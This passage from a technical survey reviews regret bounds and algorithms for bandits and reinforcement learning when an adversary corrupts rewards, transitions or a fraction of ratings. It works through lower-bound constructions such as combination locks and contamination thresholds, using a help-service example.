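The theorem describes growth rates and has little bearing on runs of ordinary length. If the coefficient of C in the guarantee is 1, the inequalities in the proof hold only when T is above about 10³⁰. The theorem also doesn't rule out an average regret of order C + log T, because the bad event in the proof is rare.

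A strong adversary could do much more damage to this seller. Suppose regret in the clean market never exceeds 100 over 10,000 rounds, so the seller posts at most 200 prices above 1/2. If the products are really worth 1, an adversary that sees each price can turn every acceptance at those high prices into a refusal. The seller then charges at most 1/2 in at least 9,800 rounds and loses at least 9,800 × 0.5 = 4,900. This is the same as the two-answer argument, with high prices in place of answer B.

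### Choosing a guess

A designer facing a strong adversary has to decide how large a corruption budget to withstand, unless the contexts make the problem easier. The algorithm of He and colleagues takes a guess G at the budget C as input. The regret is of order d√T + dG if G is at least C, but their theorem guarantees only the trivial bound of order T if G is below C.

Consider the help service with five answers, treated as five dimensions, and a million rounds. Suppose each inferior answer has a gap of 0.2, so that regret cannot exceed 200,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

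| Guess | Regret if the true budget is no larger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 55,000 |
| 40,000 | 205,000 |

Each unit by which the guess exceeds the true budget raises the regret bound by five units. With a true budget of 2,000, a guess of 10,000 raises the bound from 15,000 to 55,000. A guess of 40,000 makes the bound useless, because it exceeds the most the service could lose.

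The guarantee no longer holds once the true budget exceeds the guess, but regret may not become linear at that point. Suppose the guess is 1,000 and regret without corruption is at most 10,000. The attack by He and colleagues then needs a budget of 4 × 10,000/4 = 10,000. For budgets between 1,000 and 10,000, these theorems don't determine whether regret is linear.

The better guess also depends on how likely each budget is. Suppose the true budget is either 1,000 or 10,000, and treat the bounds as the actual losses. If the larger budget has a 5% chance, guessing 1,000 gives an average loss of 0.95 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 200,000 = 19,500, compared with 55,000 for guessing 10,000. Guessing 10,000 is better only when the chance of the larger budget exceeds about 24%.

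Guessing high makes more sense in longer runs. Over ten million rounds with the same two possible budgets, the most the service could lose is 2,000,000, while the extra loss from the higher guess is still 45,000. The higher guess is then better if the chance of the larger budget exceeds about 2.3%.

The designer may be unable to tell from the ratings that the guess was too low. In the two-answer attack, the learner receives exactly the ratings it would receive if B were a poor answer and nobody had tampered with them. Detecting the attack requires information that the adversary doesn't control, such as a sample of ratings from verified users.

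## Reinforcement learning with a limited budget of corrupted transitions

So far, the adversary could change only the reward an action appears to earn. In a Markov decision process, it can also change the state the action leads to. Suppose the help service holds conversations of H = 10 turns, and its opening question sends the user down one of two paths. Every later turn earns 1 on the good path and 0 on the bad path. If an intruder reroutes the user after the first turn, the nine later ratings are uncorrupted, but they come from a path the user would not otherwise have taken. The service still attributes those ratings to its opening question.

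A version of the two-arm proof applies to corrupted transitions. Opening A leads to the good path in one environment, and opening B does in the other. During the attack, the adversary makes both openings lead to each path with probability 1/2, so the learner cannot tell the environments apart. Averaged over the two environments, it loses 9/2 = 4.5 per conversation on the true process. The attack changes one probability from 1 to 1/2 and another from 0 to 1/2, a total change of 1 per conversation, so a budget of 200 lasts 200 conversations. This forces a loss of at least 900 in one environment, or C(H − 1)/2 in general. With ratings alone, the two-arm proofs gave a loss of 100 or 200 for the same budget.

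From here on, T is the number of episodes, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

### Measuring corrupted transitions

Papers on this problem measure the budget in several ways.

- **Corrupted episodes.** Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, count the episodes in which the adversary changes anything. Within such an episode, it may replace the whole process.
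- **Summed reward change and summed transition change.** Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, keep two totals, Cʳ and Cᵖ. At each step of each episode they take the largest change at any state and action, then add these up. The size of a transition change is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states, so it is at most 2.
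- **Change in value.** Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, merge rewards and transitions. They give every state a value between 0 and 1, and ask how far the adversary can move an action's reward plus the expected value of the next state. The charge for an episode is H times the largest such move, with rewards scaled so that an episode pays at most 1.
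- **Probability ratio.** Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, charge only for the state and action that the learner actually meets. The charge is the largest value of |altered probability / true probability − 1| over the possible next states, and each of the H steps has its own budget C.

The table compares three attacks on a learner in an example with 10,000 conversations of ten turns each. At one point in the conversation, a certain answer satisfies the user with probability 0.9 and confuses the user with probability 0.1. To calculate the ratio, we assume the learner gives that answer at that point in half of the affected conversations.

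| Measure | 0.9 becomes 0.6 in 100 conversations | 0.9 becomes 0.897 in all 10,000 | Everything replaced in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Summed reward change | 0 | 0 | up to 1,000 |
| Summed transition change | 60 | 60 | up to 2,000 |
| Change in value | 300 | 300 | up to 1,100 |
| Probability ratio | 150 | 150 | not allowed |

The ratio model rules out the last attack because the adversary cannot send the learner to a state that the true process could never reach from the current state.

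The way the corruption budget is measured can add or remove a factor of the episode length H in a bound. Suppose the adversary hides which of two answers is better at every step for C episodes. The learner then loses CH/2. This loss is H/2 times the budget if the budget counts corrupted episodes, but only half the budget if it sums the changes in reward, which total CH. A bound with an extra H may reflect a budget that allows more corruption per unit rather than a harder problem.

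### A separate bandit at every stage

In the example with two openings, only one decision matters. Ye and colleagues prove a larger bound with a process that hides a different bandit problem at each stage of the episode. It has d actions and four states:

- x₀ is the starting state. At each stage the learner moves on to x₁ with probability 1/H, whatever it does, and otherwise stays.
- x₁ is the decision state. Each stage has its own good action, drawn at random, which leads to x₂ with probability 3/4. The other actions lead to x₂ with probability 1/4. If the learner does not reach x₂, it goes to x₃.
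- x₂ is the goal. The learner stays there and earns 1 at the end of the episode.
- x₃ is a dead end that pays nothing.

A wrong action at x₁ reduces the reward by 1/2. Knowing the good action for stage 4 does not help at stage 5, so the learner has to solve about H bandit problems with d arms each, and it can try at most one of these problems per episode.

When the learner is in x₁ and picks the good action for that stage, the adversary lowers the probability of reaching the goal from 3/4 to 1/4, which makes the action look like all the others. This triples the probability of reaching the dead end, so each change uses 3 − 1 = 2 units of the stage's budget, which allows C/2 such changes. As in the ten-arm example, the learner has to try each action more than C/2 times to be sure of finding the good one.

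Ye and colleagues conclude that the first dC/2 visits to x₁ at a given stage add at least (d − 1)C/16 to the expected regret. Their printed proof includes the incorrect claim that at least half the actions get fewer than C/2 picks on average. This fails for a learner that spreads dC/2 picks evenly, since every action then gets exactly C/2. Counting pairs of actions, as in the ten-arm example, repairs the step and gives the stronger bound (d − 1)C/8, so the stated bound still holds.

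The proof also has to count visits. A bandit learner faces its problem in every round, but this learner may be anywhere when a given stage arrives, and a stage at which it rarely visits x₁ adds little regret. The probability of being in x₁ at a given stage is at least 1/(eH), where e is about 2.718, so dC/2 visits take on the order of dCH episodes. The paper shows that e·dCH + 2e²H² ln(1/δ) episodes are enough with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 1/32, adding up stages 2 to H − 1 gives the theorem: once T is of order dCH + H², every learner, even one that knows C, has expected regret of at least

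(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64

on some instance.

For d = 10, H = 12 and C = 100, the bound is 141 and requires about 40,000 episodes. The repaired count raises the bound to about 1,050. In a run of 1,000 episodes, the learner would visit x₁ at most 83 times per stage on average, far short of the 500 visits used in the proof.

The bound has a factor of H because each stage has its own corruption budget C. In this example the budgets total 1,000, and dividing the bound by that total gives (d − 1)/64, which doesn't depend on H. The bound also depends on the scale of the rewards, which here sum to at most 1 per episode. If the goal gave a reward of 1 at every remaining step, a mistake at stage h would lose (H − h)/2 instead of 1/2, and the same argument would give a bound of order H²dC.

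The factor d comes from the adversary's timing. If corruption is measured by the summed transition change, every disguise the adversary plans counts against its budget, even in episodes where the learner never reaches x₁. Each disguise uses 1 unit per stage, so with ten stages per episode, a budget of 1,000 lasts only 100 episodes. A learner that picks at random loses about 26 over those 100 episodes.

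The bound is tight in d, H and C, up to logarithms, in the model for which it was proved. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps every transition model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and acts on the most optimistic of them. It gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar states and actions, as the weighted regression of He and colleagues does for linear bandits. When the transition probabilities are linear in d features, the corruption term in its guarantee is of order dCH. The guarantee assumes known rewards and a limit on the ratio between the candidate models' probabilities and the true ones. The algorithm also takes an assumed budget as input and has to search through all the candidate models.

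### Why action elimination gets lost

Many robust bandit algorithms rely on action elimination. Lykouris and colleagues prove that this method fails in long episodes, even without corruption.

The example is a combination lock with H + 1 states. In each of the H states along the path, one action leads to the next state and all others lead to a dead end. Only the right action in the last of these states gives a reward of 1. The theorem covers learners that keep a confidence interval for the value of each action, drop an action only when its interval lies wholly below another's, and choose uniformly at random among the rest. On every problem, the intervals must all be correct with probability at least 1/2. If T is at most A^H/4, such a learner has expected regret of at least T/8.

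1. Compare the lock with an empty copy that has the same transitions but no reward. In the copy, all actions are equally good, so a learner with correct intervals never drops one.
2. With nothing dropped, the learner enters the full combination with probability A^(−H) in each episode. Over at most A^H/4 episodes, it does so at all with probability at most 1/4.
3. Until it does, the lock and the copy give it the same feedback. With probability at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, it therefore goes through the whole run in the real lock without dropping an action or finding the reward.
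4. In that case it loses almost 1 per episode, so its expected regret is at least T/8.

With five actions and ten steps, A^H/4 is about 2.4 million, so regret over a million episodes is at least 125,000. In an ordinary five-armed bandit, however, uniform sampling tries each remaining arm at least a fifth of the time.

The theorem rules out only this class of methods. A learner that returned to the furthest state it had reached and tried a new action there would open this lock after at most 10 × 4 = 40 failed episodes. Optimistic algorithms do something similar, because they assign high values to whatever they have rarely tried. But corruption easily misleads standard optimistic algorithms, which is why robust bandit methods use elimination instead.

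Lykouris and colleagues combine the two ideas. As in the subsampling method for bandits, several learners run in parallel, and those more tolerant of corruption limit the actions available to the rest. Each learner then chooses optimistically among the remaining actions. Different learners would steer the episode to different states, so the algorithm sometimes switches to a more tolerant learner partway through to let it collect data in the states that the others visit.

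### From products to sums

The first algorithm's regret bound includes a corruption term of order C√T + C², ignoring factors of S, A and H, so it guarantees nothing once more than about √T episodes are corrupted. Lykouris and colleagues show that a simpler method avoids the C√T term when the learner knows an upper bound on C. The method adds a bonus proportional to C/n to the estimated value of an action it has tried n times in a given state. Over the whole run, these bonuses add up to about C log T for each state-action pair, or SA · C log T in total, times a power of H.

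Chen and colleagues were the first to replace the product with a sum when C is unknown. Their algorithm treats each policy as an arm and allocates trials as Gupta and colleagues do for bandits. Policies can share data because a transition recorded under one policy can help simulate another. If collecting the data takes longer than it should, the algorithm takes this as a sign of corrupted transitions and restarts the phase.

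The resulting bound is additive but not linear, since it contains the term (Cᵖ)²/H. With H = 10, that term is 1,000 for Cᵖ = 100 and 100,000 for Cᵖ = 1,000. An adversary can cause this loss by planting false estimates in one phase without triggering a restart, then forcing repeated restarts in the next while the learner keeps acting on the false estimates. The algorithm is also impractical because its computing time grows with the number of policies. Eleven states, five actions and ten steps allow 5^110 policies, a number with 77 digits. The regret depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, which is about 177 here.

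Wei and colleagues use model selection to achieve regret of order √T + C without knowing C. Their algorithm is efficient when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They measure regret on the true process, and the rate matches a lower bound by Wu and colleagues in its dependence on C and T.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, let the adversary choose the losses freely in every episode and limit only the changes to the transitions, measured by Cᵖ. They measure regret on the altered process, where changes to the losses add nothing to the bound. Their regret bound is √T + Cᵖ up to logarithmic factors, whether or not the learner knows Cᵖ.

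Corrupted transitions create a difficulty similar to the one in adversarial linear bandits. The learner sees the loss in a state only when it visits that state, so it divides each observed loss by an upper bound u on the probability of the visit. Corruption can raise that probability above u, which inflates the estimated loss and makes a good policy look bad. The error in one episode can be as large as the corruption in that episode divided by u, and the learner doesn't know how much corruption each episode contains.

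The algorithm therefore subtracts a bonus large enough for the worst possible episode, but only a limited number of times. It groups the values of u into bands, each spanning a factor of two. In each band, a state gets the full bonus of 4H/u for the first Cᵖ/(2H) episodes and none afterwards. An adversary with budget Cᵖ can fully corrupt only about that many episodes, so the bonuses cover the total error. The bonuses add up to order Cᵖ log T when weighted by how often the learner expects to visit the state.

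The table leaves out S, A, H, d and logarithms.

| Source | Budget | Adversary acts | Regret on | Budget known? | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | corrupted episodes | before the draw | true process | no | C√T + C² |
| Lykouris and colleagues, simpler method | corrupted episodes | before the draw | true process | yes | C |
| Chen and colleagues | Cʳ and Cᵖ | before the draw | true process | no | Cʳ + Cᵖ + (Cᵖ)² + CᵖCʳ |
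| Chen and colleagues | Cʳ and Cᵖ | after the draw | true process | no | (Cʳ)² + (Cᵖ)² |
| Wei and colleagues | change in value | before the draw | true process | no | C |
| Jin and colleagues | Cᵖ | before the run | altered process | no | Cᵖ |
| Ye and colleagues | ratio, per stage | after the draw | true process | yes | C |

Jin and colleagues convert a guarantee for the altered process into one for the true process by adding a term of order Cᵖ plus the total change in the losses. Their result therefore implies the √T + C rate for the true process. That rate does not imply their result, because if the adversary changes the losses in every episode and leaves the transitions alone, a guarantee for the true process can become linear in T, while theirs stays at √T.

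### Factors that remain unmatched

Two papers summarise these results in their reviews of earlier work. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) lists a rate of √T plus both corruption totals for the true process and √T + Cᵖ for the altered one. It describes the first rate as matched only up to terms that do not depend on T, so the comparison ignores S, A and H. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) describes the bounds of Ye and colleagues as near-optimal and notes that few studies let the adversary choose the transitions in every episode.

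The omitted factors are large. In the theorem of Jin and colleagues, each unit of transition change adds HS⁴A to the bound, before logarithms. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, that is 500,000. Regret over a million episodes cannot exceed ten million, so the guarantee is empty once the budget reaches 20. The example with two openings shows that a unit of transition change must add at least (H − 1)/2, or 4.5, to regret on the true process. The methods based on bonuses depend less on S, with a factor of SA times an unspecified power of H, though they measure the budget differently. These results don't settle whether any dependence on S or A is necessary against an adversary that acts before the draw.

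Under the strong adversary, the gap is instead between learners that know an upper bound on C and learners that don't. Ye and colleagues' linear rate in C requires such a bound, while Chen and colleagues' method works without one but has a guarantee that worsens with C². Some loss from not knowing the budget is unavoidable. An ordinary bandit is a one-step decision process, so the limits for bandit learners that don't know the budget apply here too.

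When there are too many states to list, computing time becomes an obstacle. Wei and colleagues show that straightforward extensions of standard linear algorithms can lose order √(CT) when the adversary corrupts only C of T episodes. Like the result on action elimination, this applies only to particular algorithms. Their own method for linear decision processes reaches √T + C but is computationally inefficient. For C = 100 and T = 1,000,000, √(CT) is 10,000 and √T + C is 1,100.

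Wei and colleagues' bound improves on easier problems. If the best policy is better than the second-best by Δ, √T can be replaced with 1/Δ whenever that is smaller. A finer measure sums the reciprocals of the individual actions' gaps over all states, and can be much smaller than 1/Δ. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a learner that doesn't know C can achieve this finer rate while keeping the corruption term linear.

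## Transitions that an adversary may choose in every episode

The regret bounds for corrupted transitions grow with the corruption budget, so they become vacuous when an adversary may choose new transitions in every episode. Because there is no longer a true process, regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy under the same sequence of transitions. Learning is still possible in principle, but the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the episode length H.

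### Changing losses are easier than changing transitions

If the transitions are fixed but unknown and only the losses change, the learner can do much better. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order H√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the total number of states across all steps. This matches a known lower bound. With ten steps, five states at each step and two actions, the rate is 100√T. Over a million episodes that is 100,000, compared with a maximum possible loss of ten million.

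This comparison uses only the leading terms. In this example, the full guarantee also contains a fixed term of about five billion, so the guarantee is informative only after more than 500 million episodes. An older rate, HS√(AT), gives 707,000 for a million episodes. A special case of a theorem in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* achieves that rate with a fixed term of about 50,000.

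Fixed transitions help because a policy's expected number of visits to each state is then the same in every episode. The learner can estimate these expected counts once and combine them with whatever losses the adversary picks.

When the transitions change between conversations, even their exact average can give wrong predictions. Suppose that in odd-numbered conversations the opening leads to state u, from which the conversation ends well, while state v would lead to a bad ending. In even-numbered conversations, u and v swap roles, so every conversation ends well. In the average process, the opening leads to u and v equally often, and each leads to a good ending only half the time, so half of all conversations would end badly.

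### A combination lock with shuffled labels

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that regret can be exponential in H. The proof uses a combination lock with states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1 at each step.

1. The adversary fixes a secret rule for each step. The rule is either "match" (take the action with the same number as the state) or "switch" (take the other one). There are 2^H combinations of rules, and the secret one never changes.
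2. Before each episode, the adversary tosses a coin for every step to decide which of its two states lies on the good path.
3. A learner on the good path that follows the rule moves to the next good state. A learner that breaks it moves to the bad path and stays there.
4. Only the end of the episode pays. The reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε on the good path and 1/2 − ε on the bad path.

In the formal version the learner starts on the bad path in half of all episodes, which affects only the constants.

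The states are uninformative because a fair coin toss decides which of the two numbers the good state has. The learner sees that number after a correct action and the other number after a wrong one, so each number is equally likely in either case.

Suppose a learner in a three-step lock sees states 0, 1, 1 and takes actions 0, 0, 1. It has followed the rules match, switch, match. If the secret is match, switch, switch, the learner made only one mistake, but its feedback has the same distribution as if it had broken all three rules. An episode therefore tests a single combination, and a bad result is evidence against that combination but does not indicate which of the others is closer to the secret.

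Unlike in the fixed lock of the previous section, the learner can't return to the furthest state it reached, because it can't tell how far it got.

To turn this into a lower bound, Tian and colleagues convert any learner for the lock into a learner for a bandit with 2^H arms, one for each combination. The bandit learner shows the lock learner random states, works out which combination its actions follow, pulls that arm and passes back the reward. The lock learner receives the same feedback as in the real lock, so the bandit lower bound applies to it, and its regret is at least of order √(2^H · T), or T if that is smaller.

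In a version without noise, the secret combination gives a reward of 1, every other combination gives 0, and the learner always starts on the good path. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 combinations. In 524,288 episodes the learner can test at most half of them, and on average it misses about 393,000 units of reward.

The proof uses a fairly weak adversary, which can make all its random choices before the run and never reacts to the learner. The best policy is also the same in every episode and depends only on the current step and state. The bound holds even for learners that store everything they have observed.

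### A less ambitious target

Tian and colleagues study games in which an opponent's hidden moves determine the transitions. Because of the lower bound, they compare the learner with a weaker benchmark, the minimax value, which is the average reward it could guarantee against an opponent that always minimized that reward. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark is of order H²(SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where S, here and in the rest of this section, is the number of states per step. With five states, two actions and ten steps, this rate falls below the maximum possible loss only after 10,000 episodes.

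However, this standard is much weaker. In the lock, a hostile opponent could always send the learner to the bad path, so a learner that never finds the combination has no regret by this measure, even though a good fixed policy was available throughout.

### When the best policy needs a memory

With fixed transitions, some optimal policy is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step and state. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which changing transitions make every Markov policy suboptimal.

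The example has five episodes and two transition laws. In three episodes, the learner passes through a starred state and then reaches a circled state, where action 0 is right. In the other two, it reaches the same circled state by a different route, and action 1 is right. A Markov policy must act the same way in the circled state in all five episodes, so the best it can do is choose action 0 and lose 2/5 on average. A policy that can depend on the route loses nothing, because the learner can tell from the route which law the adversary chose.

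The algorithm in that paper competes with the best policy of this kind, one that may use the whole history of the episode. It doesn't estimate the transitions at all. The expected loss of a policy π in episode t is a sum over all trajectories τ, the possible sequences of states and actions:

Σ_τ Π_π(τ) · F_t(τ) · ℓ_t(τ)

Here Π_π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the trajectory, F_t(τ) is the product of the transition probabilities, and ℓ_t(τ) is the loss. The learner controls only Π_π(τ), which it knows exactly.

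After each episode, the algorithm estimates the loss of the observed trajectory by dividing the observed loss by the probability of its own choices along that trajectory, and records zero for every other trajectory. The estimate for each trajectory τ equals F_t(τ) · ℓ_t(τ) on average, whatever the adversary did. The algorithm then chooses the policy that minimises the estimated past loss plus a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too fast.

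The estimates are very noisy. A learner that picks between two actions at random for ten steps divides each loss by 1/1,024, so a loss of 1 counts as 1,024. Adding a small constant to the divisor limits the largest estimates.

There are (SA)^H trajectories, and the regret is of order √((SA)^H · T), up to logarithms and powers of H. With five states, two actions and ten steps, (SA)^H is ten billion, so the bound falls below T only after ten billion episodes, or about 27 years for a help service with a million conversations a day.

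### How much of this is unavoidable

The paper also states a matching lower bound, though the printed proof has a gap. The stated bound is that regret is at least √((SA)^H · T)/128 when T exceeds 4(SA)^H · log T, and at least T/(128 log² T) for smaller T.

The proof draws the secret policy at random in two parts. The first part is chosen from a list of A^H/2 candidates and is shared by all S^H possible sequences of states. The second part is a separate bit for each sequence, which determines the last action. When the proof measures how fast the learner can identify the shared part, it counts only the episodes with one particular sequence of states, even though every episode provides evidence about that part. In the example, a learner could first test the 512 candidates for the shared part and then determine the bits for 9.8 million sequences, which takes far fewer tests than checking every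 candidate separately for every sequence.

The paper also gives a simpler argument that does not have this problem. Suppose the adversary picks a random sequence of ten states for each conversation and ignores the learner's first nine actions. The right last action depends on the entire sequence. Each sequence is then a separate bandit problem with A arms, and regret is at least of order √(S^H · A · T).

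Even with only five states there are 9.8 million sequences, so in a run of a million conversations, about 950,000 involve a sequence the learner hasn't seen before. In those conversations the learner can only guess between the two actions, so it loses about 475,000 of them even if the rewards have no noise.

The simpler bound stays of order T until about 20 million episodes, which is 20 days for the service with a million conversations a day. The upper bound becomes useful after 27 years. Unless someone repairs the proof or finds another construction, the true figure could be anywhere between 20 days and 27 years.

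A learner that only has to compete with Markov policies needs much less data. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* extends the lock to A actions and S states and gives an algorithm that matches the resulting bound, √(A^H · S · T), up to logarithms and powers of H. In the example, A^H · S is 5,120 instead of ten billion, but it still grows exponentially in H and reaches 5.4 billion with 30 steps.

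These results explain why some papers describe the problem as intractable and others report sublinear regret. Tian and colleagues call it "statistically hard" because regret is linear unless T is at least of order 2^H. For a fixed H, the average regret per episode tends to zero as T grows, so learning is possible. Whether it is feasible depends on the episode length and on the policies the learner competes with. Over a million episodes, a ten-step lock with two actions forces regret only on the order of 32,000, but a 30-step lock has about a billion combinations, far more than the learner could try in that time.

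### What the learner gets to see

The exponential growth also requires that the learner sees only the transitions it experiences. Suppose instead that after each conversation the service receives a log of where every possible answer would have led at every point. In the lock, the service could find the whole combination from one such log, because the two actions lead to different places only from the good state.

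*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* derives regret rates for this case, again measured against Markov policies. If the log also contains all the losses, the best possible rate is √(H³ST log A). In the example, this is about 59,000 over a million episodes, in which the learner could lose at most ten million. If the learner sees only the losses it incurs, an algorithm achieves √(H³S²AT log A), or about 186,000.

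### When only some steps are adversarial

In many systems only a few points are vulnerable, such as one router in a network or the step where a help service hands a user to another department. Most transitions then follow a fixed law, but the adversary may choose the others freely in every episode. Even one such transition per episode makes the corruption budget grow linearly with T, so guarantees that assume a limited budget don't help.

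*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* shows that the exponent then depends on the number of adversarial steps, Λ, instead of H. The algorithm records the state, action and next state at each adversarial step. The probability of a path through the episode is the product of two factors. The first depends on the policy and the fixed transitions, and is the same in every episode. The second is the probability that the adversary's transitions produce the recorded outcomes. The algorithm optimises over the first factor and treats the second as part of a changing loss, which it can already handle.

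The number of possible records grows exponentially with Λ. With five states and two actions, there are 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 possible records for one adversarial step and up to 2,500 for two. Consecutive adversarial steps have fewer, because each record must begin in the state where the previous one ended.

The table shows how many episodes it takes for the leading term to fall below the maximum possible loss, again with five states and two actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first two result columns are for competing with policies that use history.

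| Adversarial steps | Scattered | Consecutive | Consecutive, Markov policies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 62,500,000 | 500,000 | 4,000 |

With ten steps, learning the fixed transitions alone takes about 5,000 episodes, so the smaller entries are too low. The figures for consecutive steps use the theorem's rate, which is √S times the rate in the abstract.

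To run these algorithms, the learner needs to know which steps are adversarial. If it knows only how many there are, it can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of that size, which means 36 copies for two adversarial steps among nine transitions. Exp3 then selects which copy acts in each episode.

A copy learns only from episodes in which it acts, so the method picks a copy uniformly at random in a fraction ξ of episodes. This exploration adds about ξT to the regret, and errors in the estimates add about √(T/ξ). Setting ξ = T^(−1/3) makes both terms T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is then 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The researchers doubt that this increase is necessary, because it comes from treating the copies as black boxes. An algorithm that worked out from the data which steps behave adversarially might avoid it.

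### Too little data or too much computation

The lock shows that the learner may not have enough data, even with unlimited computing power. According to Tian and colleagues, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that achieving sublinear regret against adversarial transitions is also computationally hard, even when the learner sees all the losses and transitions after each episode.

The data are sufficient in that setting, since a known algorithm reaches the rate of about 59,000 above. It keeps a weight for every Markov policy and shifts weight towards the policies that would have done well. In the example, a policy makes 50 two-way choices, one for each state and step, so the algorithm keeps 2^50 weights, or about 10^15. By the hardness result, no polynomial-time algorithm can replace this one in general.

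With hidden transitions, a learner can face both obstacles. The main algorithm in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* solves an optimisation problem with (SA)^H variables in every episode. The paper also outlines a variant that updates only the choices along the observed path, which takes on the order of SAH operations, or 100 in the example. This lower computation is consistent with the hardness result, because the learner would still need exponentially many episodes.

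Partially adversarial transitions also make the problem computationally easier, at least for one of the two algorithms. The algorithm that competes with history-dependent policies runs in time polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, H and T. The one for Markov policies needs less data but is computationally inefficient, and it is an open question whether an algorithm can achieve the same regret in time polynomial in S, H, T and A^Λ.

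## Telling arms apart when a fraction of rewards is contaminated

The learners in the previous section could find a good policy given enough episodes. But if an adversary contaminates a constant share of the ratings, even an unlimited number of ratings may not be enough to tell which of two answers is better.

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the standard model in 1964. Each observation of an arm comes from the arm's true distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution H that the adversary chooses. The learner therefore sees draws from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, without knowing which ones are genuine. H can differ between arms and change over time. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) applied this model to best-arm identification, where the learner samples the arms for a while and then names one as the best.

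The adversary has no budget to save here, so seeing the chosen arm first does not help it, and weak and strong adversaries are equally powerful.

### The threshold for yes-or-no ratings

Suppose honest users give answer A a 1 with probability p and answer B a 1 with the smaller probability q, so that Δ = p − q. If the adversary replaces A's contaminated ratings with 0, A's observed share of 1s falls to (1 − ε)p. If it replaces B's with 1, B's share rises to (1 − ε)q + ε. It can therefore make the two answers look the same whenever (1 − ε)p ≤ (1 − ε)q + ε, which simplifies to

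Δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

The adversary can then swap how it treats the two answers to produce the same data when B is the better one. In both environments, every rating is an independent coin toss with the same probability of a 1. As in the two-arm proof, the learner is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of the environments, and its regret on true rewards over T rounds is at least ΔT/2 in one of them.

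To make answers A and B, with honest averages of 0.7 and 0.5, look equally good, the adversary needs to contaminate one rating in six. A's average falls to 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.583, and B's rises to 0.5 × 5/6 + 1/6 = 0.583.

*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) derives this threshold for pairs of answers whose shares add up to 1, such as 0.55 and 0.45. It gives the threshold as Δ ≤ 2σε/√(1 − 2ε), where σ is the standard deviation of a rating. For such a pair, σ = √(1 − Δ²)/2, and substituting this gives Δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε) again.

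The threshold is about 0.0101 for ε = 0.01, 0.111 for ε = 0.1, and exactly 1 for ε = 0.5. The mean yes-or-no ratings of two arms cannot differ by more than 1, so an adversary that controls half the ratings can hide any difference. The same is true for every other kind of reward, because the adversary can draw A's contaminated rewards from B's true distribution and B's from A's. Both arms then produce the same even mix of the two distributions, so the data contain no information about which arm is better.

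All of this requires contamination that differs between the arms. Altschuler and colleagues point out that the arms keep their order if they all have the same contaminating distribution. For yes-or-no ratings, the observed gap then shrinks to (1 − ε)Δ but never reverses, even when ε is above one half. If fake accounts supplied half of each answer's ratings, all of them thumbs-down, a gap of 0.2 would shrink to 0.1. The service could still find the better answer, but it would need about four times as many ratings.

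### Choosing correctly without being sure

Above the threshold, a learner with enough data can pick the answer with the higher observed share. The worst contamination leaves an observed gap of (1 − ε)Δ − ε, and the number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of that gap. For Δ = 0.2, contamination of 10% leaves a gap of 0.08, which requires about six times as many ratings as clean data. Contamination of 15% leaves 0.02, which requires about a hundred times as many, and at one in six the gap is zero, so no number of ratings is enough.

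Altschuler and colleagues define the effective gap as the true gap between two arms minus the unavoidable error in the estimates of both. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed per arm is of order one over the square of the effective gap, and they prove a matching lower bound. If the effective gap is zero or negative, no learner can guarantee a success probability above 1/2, even with infinite data.

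Ranking arms by their medians doesn't work for yes-or-no ratings. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, an arm with 70% yes answers and an arm with 60% both have a median of 1. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) rank arms by their means, for a class of rewards that includes yes-or-no ratings. Their algorithms discard the highest and lowest observations of each arm and average the rest. The algorithms need an upper bound below 1/2 on the contamination fraction ε, and the researchers assume that the best arm's lead over any other arm exceeds the combined uncertainty of the two arms' estimated means.

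A learner can pick the better arm without being sure that it is better. Suppose arms A and B have true shares of 0.7 and 0.5, and contamination of 10% turns them into 0.63 and 0.55. A learner that knows ε can infer from an observed share m that the true share lies between (m − ε)/(1 − ε) and m/(1 − ε). This puts A between 0.589 and 0.7, and B between 0.5 and 0.611. The learner correctly picks A, but it can't rule out that B is better by as much as 0.022. To be sure under the worst contamination, it would need a true gap above 2ε/(1 − ε), or 0.222 here. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the gap can therefore promise only that the chosen arm is close to the best.

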